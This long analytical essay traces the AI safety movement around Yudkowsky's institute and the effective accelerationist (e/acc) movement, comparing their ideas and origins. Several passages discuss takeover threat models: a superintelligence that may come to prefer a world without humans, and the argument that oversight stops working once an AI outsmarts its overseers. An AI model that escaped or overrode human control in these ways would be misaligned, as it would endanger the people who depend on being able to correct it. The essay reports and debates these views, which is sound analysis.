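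For several years its staff worked on the mathematics of trustworthy reasoning. One problem was how an AI could approve a successor more intelligent than itself. Because the successor is more intelligent, the AI can't predict everything it will do and has to trust its reasoning in general. The AI could try to prove that whatever the successor proves is true, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system can't prove this about itself. An AI that required such a proof could therefore approve only successors that reasoned in a weaker system than its own, and each generation would be weaker than the last. This was a precise version of a difficulty closely related to one Goertzel had feared in 2004, that a machine's goals would wear away as it rewrote itself.

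Another problem was how to be rationally uncertain about mathematics. Someone who has not calculated the billionth digit of π should give each possible digit a one-in-ten chance, although the answer is already fixed. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues found a general method called logical induction. It treats probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The method is elegant but far too slow to use.

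The institute's researchers assumed that people would one day design an AGI from principles they understood. Meanwhile, companies were training ever larger neural networks, which kept improving although nobody understood them in that way. In 2018 the institute began to keep new results secret by default, in case they helped someone to build an unsafe machine. It was well funded throughout these years by grants from Open Philanthropy and large gifts of cryptocurrency, some from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. At the end of 2020 it announced that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

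On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky made his despair public by announcing a strategy of "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, and that people should try to improve the odds a little so as to die with more dignity. Readers argued about how much of this was an April Fools' joke. In June he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which was entirely serious. One of its central points was that a team aligning a superintelligence has to succeed the first time.

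In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the largest training runs for six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because it asked for too little. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt with no exceptions for governments or armies, and said states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In 1999, by contrast, he had been ready to move his project to Australia to escape regulators. Soon after the *Time* article appeared, he said that normal people had been more willing to consider a halt than the people he was used to talking to, and that over some 22 years he had seen "a great lack of galaxy brained ideas playing out successfully".

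When he first changed his mind, he decided to stop coding until he knew how to make an AI friendly. The second time, he concluded that nobody would find out in time, so everyone had to stop. The second conclusion relies less on philosophy than the first and more on a judgement about how fast two kinds of research are moving, so new evidence could overturn it more easily.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, presents the case against building superintelligence to a general reader. They argue that companies grow their AIs more than they build them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will want once it is powerful. They compare this to evolution, which trained people to eat sugar for its energy, only for people to invent sweeteners that provide none. They argue that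 a superintelligence might end up just as far from what its makers intended, and that if it preferred a world without humans, it would be able to bring that about.

The comparison with evolution is weaker than it sounds, because companies can examine a system, retrain it and try again, which evolution cannot do. They also train on human writing, which contains a lot about what people value. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour in a weak machine is little evidence that a strong one will behave well. The same reply could be made to Goertzel's plan for artificial toddlers.

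Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement that bans the development of superintelligence and supervises the advanced chips needed to train it. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring, and that publishing research on more powerful methods should be illegal. In 2024 the institute set up a technical governance team to work on how states could verify compliance with such rules. The institute wants the halt to apply in every country because it considers a superintelligence equally dangerous wherever it is built.

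### Pacing the frontier

By 2026 the heads of the laboratories sounded more worried too. The Decoder's undated report *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* quotes Altman as expecting "a faster takeoff than I originally thought" because OpenAI's own models are speeding up its research, and he calls this stressful. In a conversation that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) described in June, Hassabis placed humanity in "the foothills of the singularity". He worried about a race to the bottom between the leading laboratories and asked for regulation that could keep up with them.

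In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that laboratories let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these whatever its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right". According to the Indian broadcaster ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg implied three days later that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

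Amodei and the institute now agree that competition is pushing AI forward too quickly. He wants laboratories to approach superintelligence at a speed that lets safety work keep up, while the institute wants nobody to approach it until people understand far more than they do now. Admitting evaluators was the easiest of his three steps, because a company can do it without falling behind its competitors. Coordinating the pace requires the companies to trust one another, which their founders have a poor record of doing.

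Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable, partly because of the rivalry between the United States and China. The LessWrong *Book review* disputes this, noting that treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons have worked between more hostile countries, and that Musk and Altman seem to have started racing for reasons unrelated to China. If that is right, coordination is more feasible than the laboratories have often assumed. In 2014 an agreement between a few men might have been enough, but a treaty would now have to restrain several rich companies and at least two governments.

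### Thiel against the people he funded

In the autumn of 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the figure in Christian prophecy who rules the world before its end. The *Washington Post* obtained recordings and reported that he named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as the sort of person he meant. Thiel said that people in earlier centuries would have imagined the Antichrist as an evil scientist, but that today it would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science.

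Without the theology, Thiel's argument is that people who are frightened enough of catastrophe will accept a world government that promises them safety, and will never get rid of it. This is a serious worry about a global halt to AI development, because inspectors would need access to data centres in every country, and some authority would have to act against a state that refused. It is a weaker reason for doing nothing, since states already inspect one another's nuclear sites without a world government, and a superintelligence controlled by one company or country could also produce a tyranny.

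Thiel also had some reason to feel that the institute had changed more than he had. When he matched donations to it in the winter of 2005, it still planned to build a superintelligence itself.

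## Are today's accelerationists descended from the Extropians?

A few are, but the best-known group, effective accelerationism (e/acc), mostly is not. It is an online movement that began in 2022, and its supporters want AI and other technology to advance without restraint. None of its known founders seems to have come from the Extropians' mailing lists. They credited the British philosopher Nick Land as an influence, and they started e/acc largely to mock effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with limited money, many of whom fear AI. Still, e/acc's supporters share the Extropians' trust in markets, some of their favourite authors and much of their mood, and some old Extropians have welcomed e/acc as a related movement.

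Critics often treat the two camps as one family. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, an opponent of both writes that accelerationism and effective altruism would be "about an inch apart" on a map of ideologies five feet wide. This claim is about the two sides' beliefs and doesn't show where either side got them.

### How e/acc began

In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos, a pun on the name of Amazon's founder, introduced effective accelerationism as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, several users asked what it was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that "accelerationism" had become just a buzzword. Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had led research on physics and AI at Alphabet's X laboratory. By the time *Forbes* revealed his name in December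 2023, the account had about 67,000 followers, according to the online magazine Dirt.

Verdon was still anonymous when he described e/acc's origins in an online conversation in early 2023. In an informal transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he and another anonymous founder, bayeslord, recall talks at three or four in the morning to audiences of five to twenty. They had bonded by "ripping on" effective altruists and AI safety. "EA was a popular movement, and we decided to troll them a bit," Verdon said. He thought a friend called Zesty had come up with e/acc's name.

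Bayeslord called effective accelerationism a "joke label" for beliefs that many people already held. The founders were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals on LessWrong, so they published a few principles and let sympathetic readers fill in the rest. He found that this also gave critics less to attack. Having so few principles also makes the movement's ancestry harder to trace, because a reader from almost any optimistic school, including an Extropian, could recognise their own beliefs in them.

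Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, also took part in the conversation. He wasn't sure he counted as a full effective accelerationist, so he described his view and asked. He thought the main problem of the previous fifty years had been too little change, and that slow growth had turned politics into a fight over who gets what. "Nailed it," Verdon replied. That September, The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023) reported that Andreessen and Garry Tan of Y Combinator appeared to have added "e/acc" to their profiles.

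### A politics derived from physics

Two months after the launch, the founders set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). They began with the physicist Jeremy England's idea of "dissipative adaptation", that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy. They argued that life began this way, and that evolution, intelligence and capitalism followed as further versions of the same process. In their account of capitalism, companies compete for resources and the economy favours those most useful to civilisation. They thought people should speed this process up and follow what they called the "will of the universe".

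They based this on a real result in physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In simplified form, it compares the probability of a change with the probability of the same change running backwards:

P(forwards) ÷ P(backwards) = e^(S/k),

where S is the total entropy that the change produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. If S is 10k, the change is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. This is why wood burns to smoke and ash, and smoke and ash do not turn back into wood.

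*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes a much larger claim, that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. The theorem does not imply this, because it compares each change only with its own reversal. A change that produces little entropy may still happen far more often than a different change that produces a lot. England's idea might supply the missing step for some physical systems, but it is still a hypothesis, and it concerns matter rather than civilisations.

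Even if a law of this kind were true, it would not determine what people should do. One commenter asked readers to imagine a doctor who declines to treat their mother's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. Thermodynamics also provides no way to distinguish a good future from a terrible one, since a machine that turned the galaxy into paperclips would use as much free energy as a happy civilisation. Jezos and bayeslord replied to a version of this worry by saying that "zombie" intelligences, which have no consciousness, would lose out in evolution to conscious ones, but they gave no evidence.

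Their better argument comes from biology. According to a theorem by the statistician R. A. Fisher, natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more. Suppose that half of an industry's output comes from firms that grow by 20 per cent a year and half from firms that do not grow, so that average growth is 10 per cent. After a year the growing firms make 120 of every 220 units, and average growth rises to

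20% × 120 ÷ 220 ≈ 10.9%.

If every firm had grown by 10 per cent, the average growth rate would have stayed at 10 per cent. Jezos and bayeslord concluded that regulators slow progress by favouring uniformity, which makes things easier to control.

This works when a bad variant harms mainly itself. A restaurant with terrible food closes and the others carry on, but if one variant can destroy all the rest, each new variant adds to the danger as well as to the speed. Verdon admitted in the 2023 conversation that more variance brings "more potential for downside", but said it also brings more upside. People who fear extinction do not think the upside makes up for the downside.

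Krieger and his colleagues had used the same two ideas, variation and selection, to justify the Extropians' politics in the 1990s. The similarity is striking, but today's accelerationists could have taken these ideas directly from Darwin and the free-market economists.

### Extropic, old Extropians and a shared bookshelf

The most obvious sign of direct descent is the name of Verdon's company, Extropic. He founded it in 2022 to make energy-efficient AI processors by a new method called thermodynamic computing, according to *Gill Verdon*, a profile by The Atlas Society, which promotes the ideas of Ayn Rand. The Extropians had used the adjective "extropic" for decades. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) defined it as describing actions, qualities or outcomes that embody or further extropy.

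A physicist who works with entropy might invent such a word on his own. It seems more likely that Verdon had met it somewhere, since he described himself as having had a "transhumanist bent" before e/acc, but a borrowed word is weak evidence of a borrowed philosophy. The two men also meant different things. More warned readers that extropy was "only a metaphor" and not a real force, whereas Verdon and bayeslord based their politics on what they took to be a literal tendency of the universe. That tendency was towards more entropy, the very thing that the Extropians had named themselves against. (The two are compatible, because a living thing keeps itself in order by making more disorder outside itself, much as a refrigerator warms the kitchen.)

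Some veteran Extropians saw the resemblance at once. Giulio Prisco, who has called himself an Extropian since the 1990s, wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that e/acc gave him "similar vibes". Most of the talk was about AI, but he thought e/acc was really about everything the Extropians used to discuss, including biotechnology, uploading and space. He looked for a reason not to call himself an effective accelerationist and found none. By then Extropic had raised $14.1 million, more than the Extropy Institute ever had.

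Max More went further and claimed e/acc as an heir. In a November 2024 notice, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he summarised his essay on e/acc's "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism" and in several Singularitarian writers. He criticised the advice to follow the universe's will, but concluded that e/acc was "more right than wrong" and proposed a variety called "long/acc", devoted to longer lives. He also cited the economics writer Noah Smith, who had praised Andreessen's "extropian enthusiasm" in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*. However, Smith was describing a mood, and More tends to credit his movement generously, as he did with Bitcoin.

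Calling the descent "unacknowledged" is also awkward, because it means that e/acc's founders gave the Extropians no credit. In the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord mentioned transhumanism only to distance themselves from it. They wrote that e/acc, unlike transhumanism, has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that minds would have to leave biology behind to reach the stars. More objected to this contrast with good reason, since uploading was one of the Extropians' dearest hopes. Anyone who had spent much time on the Extropians' list would have known this, so the mistake is some evidence that e/acc's founders did not learn their ideas there.

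The two groups' shared reading makes a better case for kinship. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023, Andreessen (2023) argued that technology is the only lasting source of growth and that more technology can solve any material problem. He ended with a list of more than fifty "patron saints" that includes Julian Simon, David Friedman and John Galt, the hero of Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, all familiar from the Extropians' reading list. Andreessen also named Louis Rossetto and Kevin Kelly, who ran *Wired* in the 1990s.

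Andreessen's list of fifty names is broad enough to include Andy Warhol, but it leaves out More, Vinge and Drexler. The only writer on it from the singularitarian movement's wider circle is Kurzweil, who was famous far beyond the movement. If Andreessen had got his optimism from the Extropians, one would expect him to name at least one of them. It seems more likely that he and the Extropians both drew on an older American libertarianism and came to similar conclusions about technology, which would make e/acc related to the Extropians rather than descended from them.

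### Nick Land and the runaway machine

Verdon and Andreessen did acknowledge Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and belonged to a research group there called the Ccru. According to the blog Divine Curation (2020), Land saw capitalism as a runaway feedback loop in which markets fund technology, technology enlarges the markets, and each round makes the next one bigger. This loop is much like the one in Yudkowsky's 1998 calculation, but it runs through the whole economy rather than a single program. The Extropians wanted such a loop to serve individual people, who would live longer and choose their own bodies and minds. In Land's version, people are only a stage in the process, and capital goes on accelerating beyond them. Ecstatic Integration, a newsletter, calls his philosophy "a nihilist version" of Californian Extropianism. This compares two movements of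 the same decade and doesn't imply that either produced the other.

Land later had a breakdown, moved to China and took up the anti-democratic politics of the blogger Curtis Yarvin. Meanwhile, "accelerationism" acquired several meanings. Some left-wing writers wanted to speed capitalism up so that its faults would drive people to overthrow it. Andreessen said that most accelerationists, on the left or the right, wanted to break things, while he just wanted more growth. Another speaker, Amjad, of the software company Replit, suggested that "effective" in the new name meant this.

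Land's influence appears in the accelerationists' own writing. In a footnote to the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord wrote that treating capitalism as a form of intelligence was "also something that Nick Land would emphasize" in what they called accelerationism's founding text. They also called the end point of acceleration the "technocapital singularity", one of his favourite terms. Andreessen credited Land with the phrase "the techno-capital machine" and named him a patron saint.

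But the influence does not go very deep. The word "also" in the footnote indicates agreement more than debt. In the 2023 conversation, Andreessen, who warned that he was no expert, summarised Land as believing that the techno-capital machine has its own goals, that nobody can stop it, and that mankind has become its slave. Eight months later, he wrote in the manifesto that the machine "works for us", keeping Land's name for the process but reversing Land's view of what it meant for people. Verdon is closer to Land, because he expects intelligence to leave the human body behind, but he presents this as good news.

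### A reaction against effective altruism

The evidence that e/acc began as a reaction is much stronger, since it comes from the founders' own account. The name imitates that of effective altruism, the movement they were making fun of. Their main text includes "counter-points" against "AGI alarmists", and in the conversation they kept returning to LessWrong, Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

Bayeslord said that a 2019 paper by Bostrom, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", had helped provoke him. Bostrom asked what would happen if somebody discovered a weapon as destructive as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home. Civilisation might then survive only with extremely effective policing and some kind of global government. Bayeslord, who said he was paraphrasing heavily, took this as a recommendation for a "global panopticon". Bostrom had described what would be necessary if such a technology existed,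 which is not the same as recommending it. But the paper understandably alarmed a libertarian who had just lived through the pandemic and who saw Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, spending money on politics.

Verdon started e/acc partly because clever friends of his had become depressed about the future after reading too much LessWrong, and he wanted to spread "a viral ideology of positivity". He launched it a month after Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post, which fits this account, but the timing may be a coincidence, because bayeslord's recollection suggests that he and Verdon had been discussing these things since that January. Verdon also called e/acc a revolt by talented engineers against the bureaucracy of large technology companies, which had little to do with effective altruism.

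Andreessen supplied the grandest comparison. He described Lenin as a crank who had written articles nobody read for years, until Russia collapsed and the German government sent him home with gold. "Beware of scribblers," he concluded, and he thought the European Union might one day do for AI safety what Germany had done for Lenin. (The warning would seem to cover the authors of manifestos as well.)

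The clearest connection between the Extropians and e/acc is through e/acc's opponents. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both taken part in the Extropians' circle, and without the safety camp they helped to create, e/acc would have had a different target and another name, if it had existed at all. But opposition to effective altruism doesn't explain e/acc's own ideas, since a socialist might dislike effective altruists just as much. Its founders took those ideas from physics and free-market economics, and to a lesser extent from Land.

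### The manifestos side by side

Some parts of e/acc's texts resemble what Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 and 2000, before he changed his mind about speeding up AI. We would expect a resemblance if e/acc had simply inherited the early Singularitarians' beliefs.

| | Yudkowsky, 1999–2000 | Jezos and bayeslord, 2022 | Andreessen, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | 150,000 deaths a day, and a growing risk of nanotechnological war | A civilisation that stops adapting and misses huge benefits | Preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder" |
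| Bans | Push research towards outlaws and rogue states | Suppress variety in a system too complex for anyone to control | Apply the Precautionary Principle, which he calls "deeply immoral" |
| Who should build | One project, at first with a worldwide open-source industry behind it | Many competitors in a free market | Entrepreneurs in free markets |
| Must humans survive? | He hoped so, but did not require it | No, provided that intelligence and consciousness spread | Yes; machines serve people, and there should be 50 billion people or more |
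| What justifies the goal | Altruism, and whatever purpose a greater mind might discover | The thermodynamic "will of the universe" | Abundance for people, through growth |

The two movements are most alike in the first row. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both counted the people who die while the world waits for AI. But Yudkowsky was waiting for a superintelligence that would end death, while Andreessen's examples are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. His argument is easier to believe, since ordinary AI might well reduce all three. But it is also weaker against the safety camp, because a ban on superintelligence would still allow AI that makes cars safer. He avoided this difficulty by condemning "any deceleration" of AI.

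Yudkowsky and bayeslord opposed bans for nearly opposite reasons. In 2000, Yudkowsky thought a ban would fail because someone would always evade it, an objection that perfect enforcement would have removed. Bayeslord feared perfect enforcement itself, because it would require the kind of surveillance described in Bostrom's paper. New technology for detecting secret data centres should therefore weaken Yudkowsky's early objection, but it would alarm e/acc's founders.

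They also disagreed about who should be in charge. In Yudkowsky's Plan, one small group would design one mind, and that mind would decide the future for everyone. Verdon and Andreessen object to this kind of central control, so they would have disagreed with Yudkowsky even when he wanted AI built quickly. He later came to favor slowing AI down, but he has always thought that a single decision, first about a design and now about a treaty, could determine whether humanity survives.

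Verdon expected a market of many specialised models, because companies hold private data that no central laboratory can collect, and no single model can be best at everything. He thought millions of teams would eventually beat a few hundred researchers in San Francisco. So far a handful of rich companies have stayed ahead, which is more competition than Yudkowsky's plan allowed for but much less than Verdon hoped for. His case also depends on no single AI getting far enough ahead to end the competition, and Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for years about whether that would happen.

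The two newer texts differ on human survival, although Andreessen named Jezos and bayeslord, who wrote the *Notes*, as patron saints. They considered it "awfully anthropocentric" to insist on the human form, and compared such views to the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. In this they are closer to the young Yudkowsky than to Andreessen, who wanted cheap electricity and cures for diseases, and called the techno-capital machine perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is". Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a boast from the Jezos account that e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

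Yudkowsky in 2000 and Verdon in 2022 were both willing to let something other than people decide humanity's purpose. Yudkowsky trusted that a more intelligent mind would also be good, until in 2002 he began to picture an AI as a peculiar law of physics. Verdon and bayeslord began with what they believed was a law of physics and recommended "having faith" in the process it drives. If Yudkowsky was right in 2002, they have adopted the assumption he abandoned, in a less plausible form, because a mind, unlike a physical process, might listen to an objection.

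### The label in 2025 and 2026

Verdon still runs Extropic and argues for acceleration. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (April 2026), he debated Vitalik Buterin, a past donor to Yudkowsky's institute, about whether anyone can or should steer AI's progress and who benefits from open-source systems. In 2023, Buterin had proposed his own variant of e/acc, called d/acc, which favours technologies that help people defend themselves. Verdon had invited such variants by describing e/acc as a framework that anyone could copy and alter.

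He now talks less about the universe and more about who owns AI. He had worried about concentrated power from the start, but by December 2024 he was discussing a "Second Amendment for AI" with *Reason*, by analogy with the American right to bear arms. Goertzel, who did come from the Extropians' list, also wants AI to have many owners. People could probably still accept this part of e/acc if its claims about thermodynamics turned out to be wrong, because fear of an AI monopoly doesn't depend on them.

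Andreessen has not disowned his manifesto. On 1 January 2026 his firm reissued a podcast episode about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). He also supported Donald Trump in the 2024 election.

The label "e/acc" is still in use, though often by people who dislike it. *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (Pam, 2025), a repost of an essay from the technology site Techdirt, accuses the movement of subordinating human dignity to technology. In November 2025, a writer for the art journal e-flux (2025) called accelerationism in general the first intellectual movement of the social media age, and wrote that the decay of the platforms where it grew up had left "a sparser and more vitriolic scene". a16z, one of the idea's main promoters, advertised the debate between Verdon and Buterin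 as being about "AI acceleration".

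## What do the two camps still share, and does it make them one ideology?

The people who want to halt AI and the people who want to speed it up still share some large and unusual beliefs. Many in both camps think that machines could soon be far more intelligent than any human, that intelligence decides most of what happens in history, and that ageing is a problem to solve. But these beliefs alone don't determine whether to build a superintelligence now, and the camps disagree completely about that. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres nevertheless group both camps in one "bundle" of ideologies with roots in eugenics. They are right about much of the ancestry and about some of Yudkowsky's long-term hopes, but the bundle is a poor guide to what the people they place in it want done.

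More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky had known one another since the Extropians' list when they debated AI in January 2026. The announcement, *AI and Human Change*, called them "Four longtime friends with different views". Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unofficial summary, reports that Yudkowsky told the others they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". That may be true of those four, but less clearly of the two camps as a whole.

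### Five beliefs, and how far each is shared

Many people on both sides believe that superintelligence is possible and may be near. In *Will AI actually destroy humanity?*, Shapira defended the claim in June 2026 that "godlike ASI is coming soon" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). When his guest doubted that there was enough electricity to train one, Shapira replied that machines would match and then exceed the energy efficiency of brains. On the optimistic side, the futurist John Smart wrote in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays–Chapter 3* that AI had begun to improve itself in February 2026, when OpenAI reported that one of its models had helped to debug its own training. This seems premature, since people still decided what to train. Goertzel expects human-level AI around 2029, so his timeline is close to Yudkowsky's. Most of what Andreessen hopes for needs only ordinary AI,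 and that is often what he means by "AI" when he argues with Yudkowsky, who means superintelligence.

The two camps agree more fully about the importance of intelligence. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, published on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that smarter people would be better even at writing treaties and establishing social norms. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto describes intelligence as the ultimate engine of progress. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* places such ideas in an "up wing" tradition, whose followers hope that technologies of intelligence will solve every other problem and make the quarrel between left and right obsolete. The obvious objection, that war and hunger do not persist simply because people are too stupid to end them, applies about equally to both camps. But their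 agreement matters less than the difference between Yudkowsky, who thinks of intelligence as the power to get whatever one wants, good or bad, and Goertzel, who expects compassion to come with it.

The old Extropians' strongest common ground is the wish to overcome death and the limits of biology. In January, More argued that everyone is dying of ageing and that blocking an AI that could cure it would also cause deaths. Yudkowsky is still a transhumanist, and he hopes for a future after a halt that includes uploaded minds and people much cleverer than any now alive. Andreessen wants to prevent early deaths, as most people do, but says much less about ending death itself.

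Both camps also tend to imagine an enormous future in space. Turing Church's *Terasem Colloquium, December 14, 2025* predicts that AI will play a "big (and in the long term dominant) role" in humanity's expansion there. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* includes the belief that minds descended from humanity "can and should spread across the stars" among the assumptions behind the quarrel between Yudkowsky and Andreessen. Both sides seem to hold this hope sincerely, but their arguments now rely on it surprisingly little. Andreessen and More count people who will die without AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to "everyone who doesn't want to die today". Nor can the value of the long future settle the dispute. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) observes that longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics, can lead people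 to criticise AI as an existential risk or to present it as a necessity.

The last belief, that a few technically able people can decide the outcome, divides the acceleration camp. Goertzel expects his own group to reach AGI first, whereas Verdon and Andreessen trust a market with many builders. In the other camp, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" guiding the world to superintelligence, though in Yudkowsky's version governments would have to stop everyone else before the team could start.

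### Smarter people before smarter machines

Research on improving human intelligence is the part of Yudkowsky's transhumanism that matters most to his present plans. As early as 2002, long before he called for a halt to AI development, he wanted someone to fund it.

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, is solvable, but that today's researchers are not yet good enough at telling a real solution from one that only looks right. They compare AI researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to making gold. Most scientists can recover from such mistakes because they can try again. Yudkowsky and Soares think people a step or two smarter than Einstein might learn to notice their own wishful thinking and stop expecting a clever idea to work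 when it won't.

Many researchers would rather have an AI solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to do so would already be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its solution. They describe humans as "pre-aligned", because a somewhat smarter person would still have a human brain and human emotions. In January, Yudkowsky similarly argued that many people start out friendly, and that others can tell whether an attempt to make them smarter has worked. He said good behaviour from a small AI reveals much less about what its goals will be when it is vastly more capable.

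The comparison is persuasive for modest improvements, though power can change people even when their brains stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that such a team might try to seize power. They would start with people who are visibly altruistic, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. They list methods for researchers to explore, including selecting embryos, editing genes (even in adult brains) and connecting brains to computers, but don't claim to know that any of these would work. Yudkowsky was also receptive to Sandberg's preferred route, simulating whole human brains. He suggested that a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads could alter one of themselves, watch what happened, and continue in small steps.

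All of this would take a long time. A critic quoted in *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancement can't win a race against the AI companies, which is why they want the halt first. They also want the enhanced researchers to have years or decades for the work. If the children took 25 years to grow up and the work took ten more, then at today's 60 million deaths a year

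35 × 60 million = 2.1 billion

people would die before anyone launched a superintelligence. Someone who expects an early launch to kill all 8.2 billion will still think this worthwhile. More, who counts the victims of ageing and doubts the prediction, has good reason to object. Enhancing adults would shorten the wait, but it is probably harder.

tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, offers a short argument that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would make extinction less likely. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level happened to be the best one. So making people more intelligent would probably help.

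The first step is doubtful, because a slightly less intelligent humanity might never have invented AI. Yudkowsky's own "Moore's Law of Mad Science" also counts against it. This half-joking rule says that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If the minimum is now 145, about 0.13 per cent of people, or 11 million, meet it. In 22½ years it would fall to 130, which about 2.3 per cent of people, or 190 million, would meet. Raising everybody's IQ by 15 points would have the same effect immediately. General enhancement is therefore safe only if smarter people are also more careful, or much better at stopping the few who aren't. Enhancing a small team chosen for their kindness avoids most of this difficulty, but it lets very few people decide the future.

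### Where the agreement ends

The camps differ most about what will happen if companies carry on as they are. Yudkowsky thinks that any superintelligence grown as a "black box", whose workings its makers do not understand, will turn out badly. More asked in January why many AIs with different training and different pressures on them would all become hostile to humans. Yudkowsky replied that a machine with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, will treat you much as a machine with one goal would. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many things but isn't going to give you a billion dollars. This explains why complicated goals don't make a single machine kind, but it doesn't answer More's question about many machines, some of which might have friendlier goals or keep the others in check.

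In *Human AI*, on her website, Vita-More accuses Yudkowsky of treating a possibility as inevitable and says his metaphors leave out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. He would presumably answer that oversight stops working once the machine is cleverer than its overseers. Goertzel is even more hopeful than Vita-More. When Shapira pointed out that two beings with different goals can come into conflict, Goertzel called this "a very childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe".

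The second major difference is over regulation. In November 2026, *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had called for a pause in training the most advanced models. Max Hodak, an entrepreneur who develops brain implants, said a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". In January, More had raised the same fear, and Yudkowsky had described how he thought enforcement could work. The United States and China would agree that nobody may build superintelligence, and if North Korea built it anyway, they would bomb its data centres with conventional weapons. Sandberg thought that treaties and their dull paperwork restrain countries more than people realise. But he warned that AI is getting smaller and more efficient, while making nuclear weapons still takes huge enrichment plants.

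Hodak's warning is a particular problem for the enhancement plan. If computing per dollar kept doubling every two years, the cost of a forbidden machine would fall about 185,000-fold over 35 years. Inspectors might start by watching a few hundred data centres and end up having to watch garages. A treaty could slow this down by controlling chip factories, but a halt lasting decades would probably still have to become more intrusive over time, as he fears.

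Yudkowsky has given up the Principle of Nonsuppression for AI. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction*, Shapira (2026) recommends a post titled "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction". Yudkowsky's position on other technologies is mixed. He and Soares want "innovation-positive" rules for human enhancement, which is close to his old view. But in January he said that biotechnology, like AI, needed to come under control, because more and more people will be able to make weapons with it. He now seems to judge each technology separately, and to want restrictions where one mistake or one madman could kill everyone.

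In 2000 he warned that anyone who learned to regulate one dangerous technology would soon want to regulate the next, and he has since done roughly that himself. The two wishes may also be hard to satisfy together, since some of the gene-editing tools that could improve a brain could also make a virus more dangerous.

### Would it matter if something replaced us?

Accelerationists disagree about whether minds that replace humanity would count as a success. Andreessen wants humans to survive, while Jezos and bayeslord do not insist on it. Yudkowsky no longer accepts humanity being exterminated by something better, but he does not object to people choosing to become far more than human. Both outcomes can be called "posthuman", so two people who welcome a posthuman future may be hoping for opposite things.

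Sandberg took a gentler view of AI succeeding humans. Natural selection favours only the spread of genes, he said, yet it "totally lost control" of humans, who care about much else. Perhaps an AI with a dull goal could likewise produce successors much richer than that goal. Yudkowsky called nature "wonderful but also pretty horrifying" and did not want to bet on a similar accident. Sandberg's example is also biased in evolution's favour, because we judge its results by the tastes it gave us, just as the descendants of a paperclip-making AI might be pleased with paperclips.

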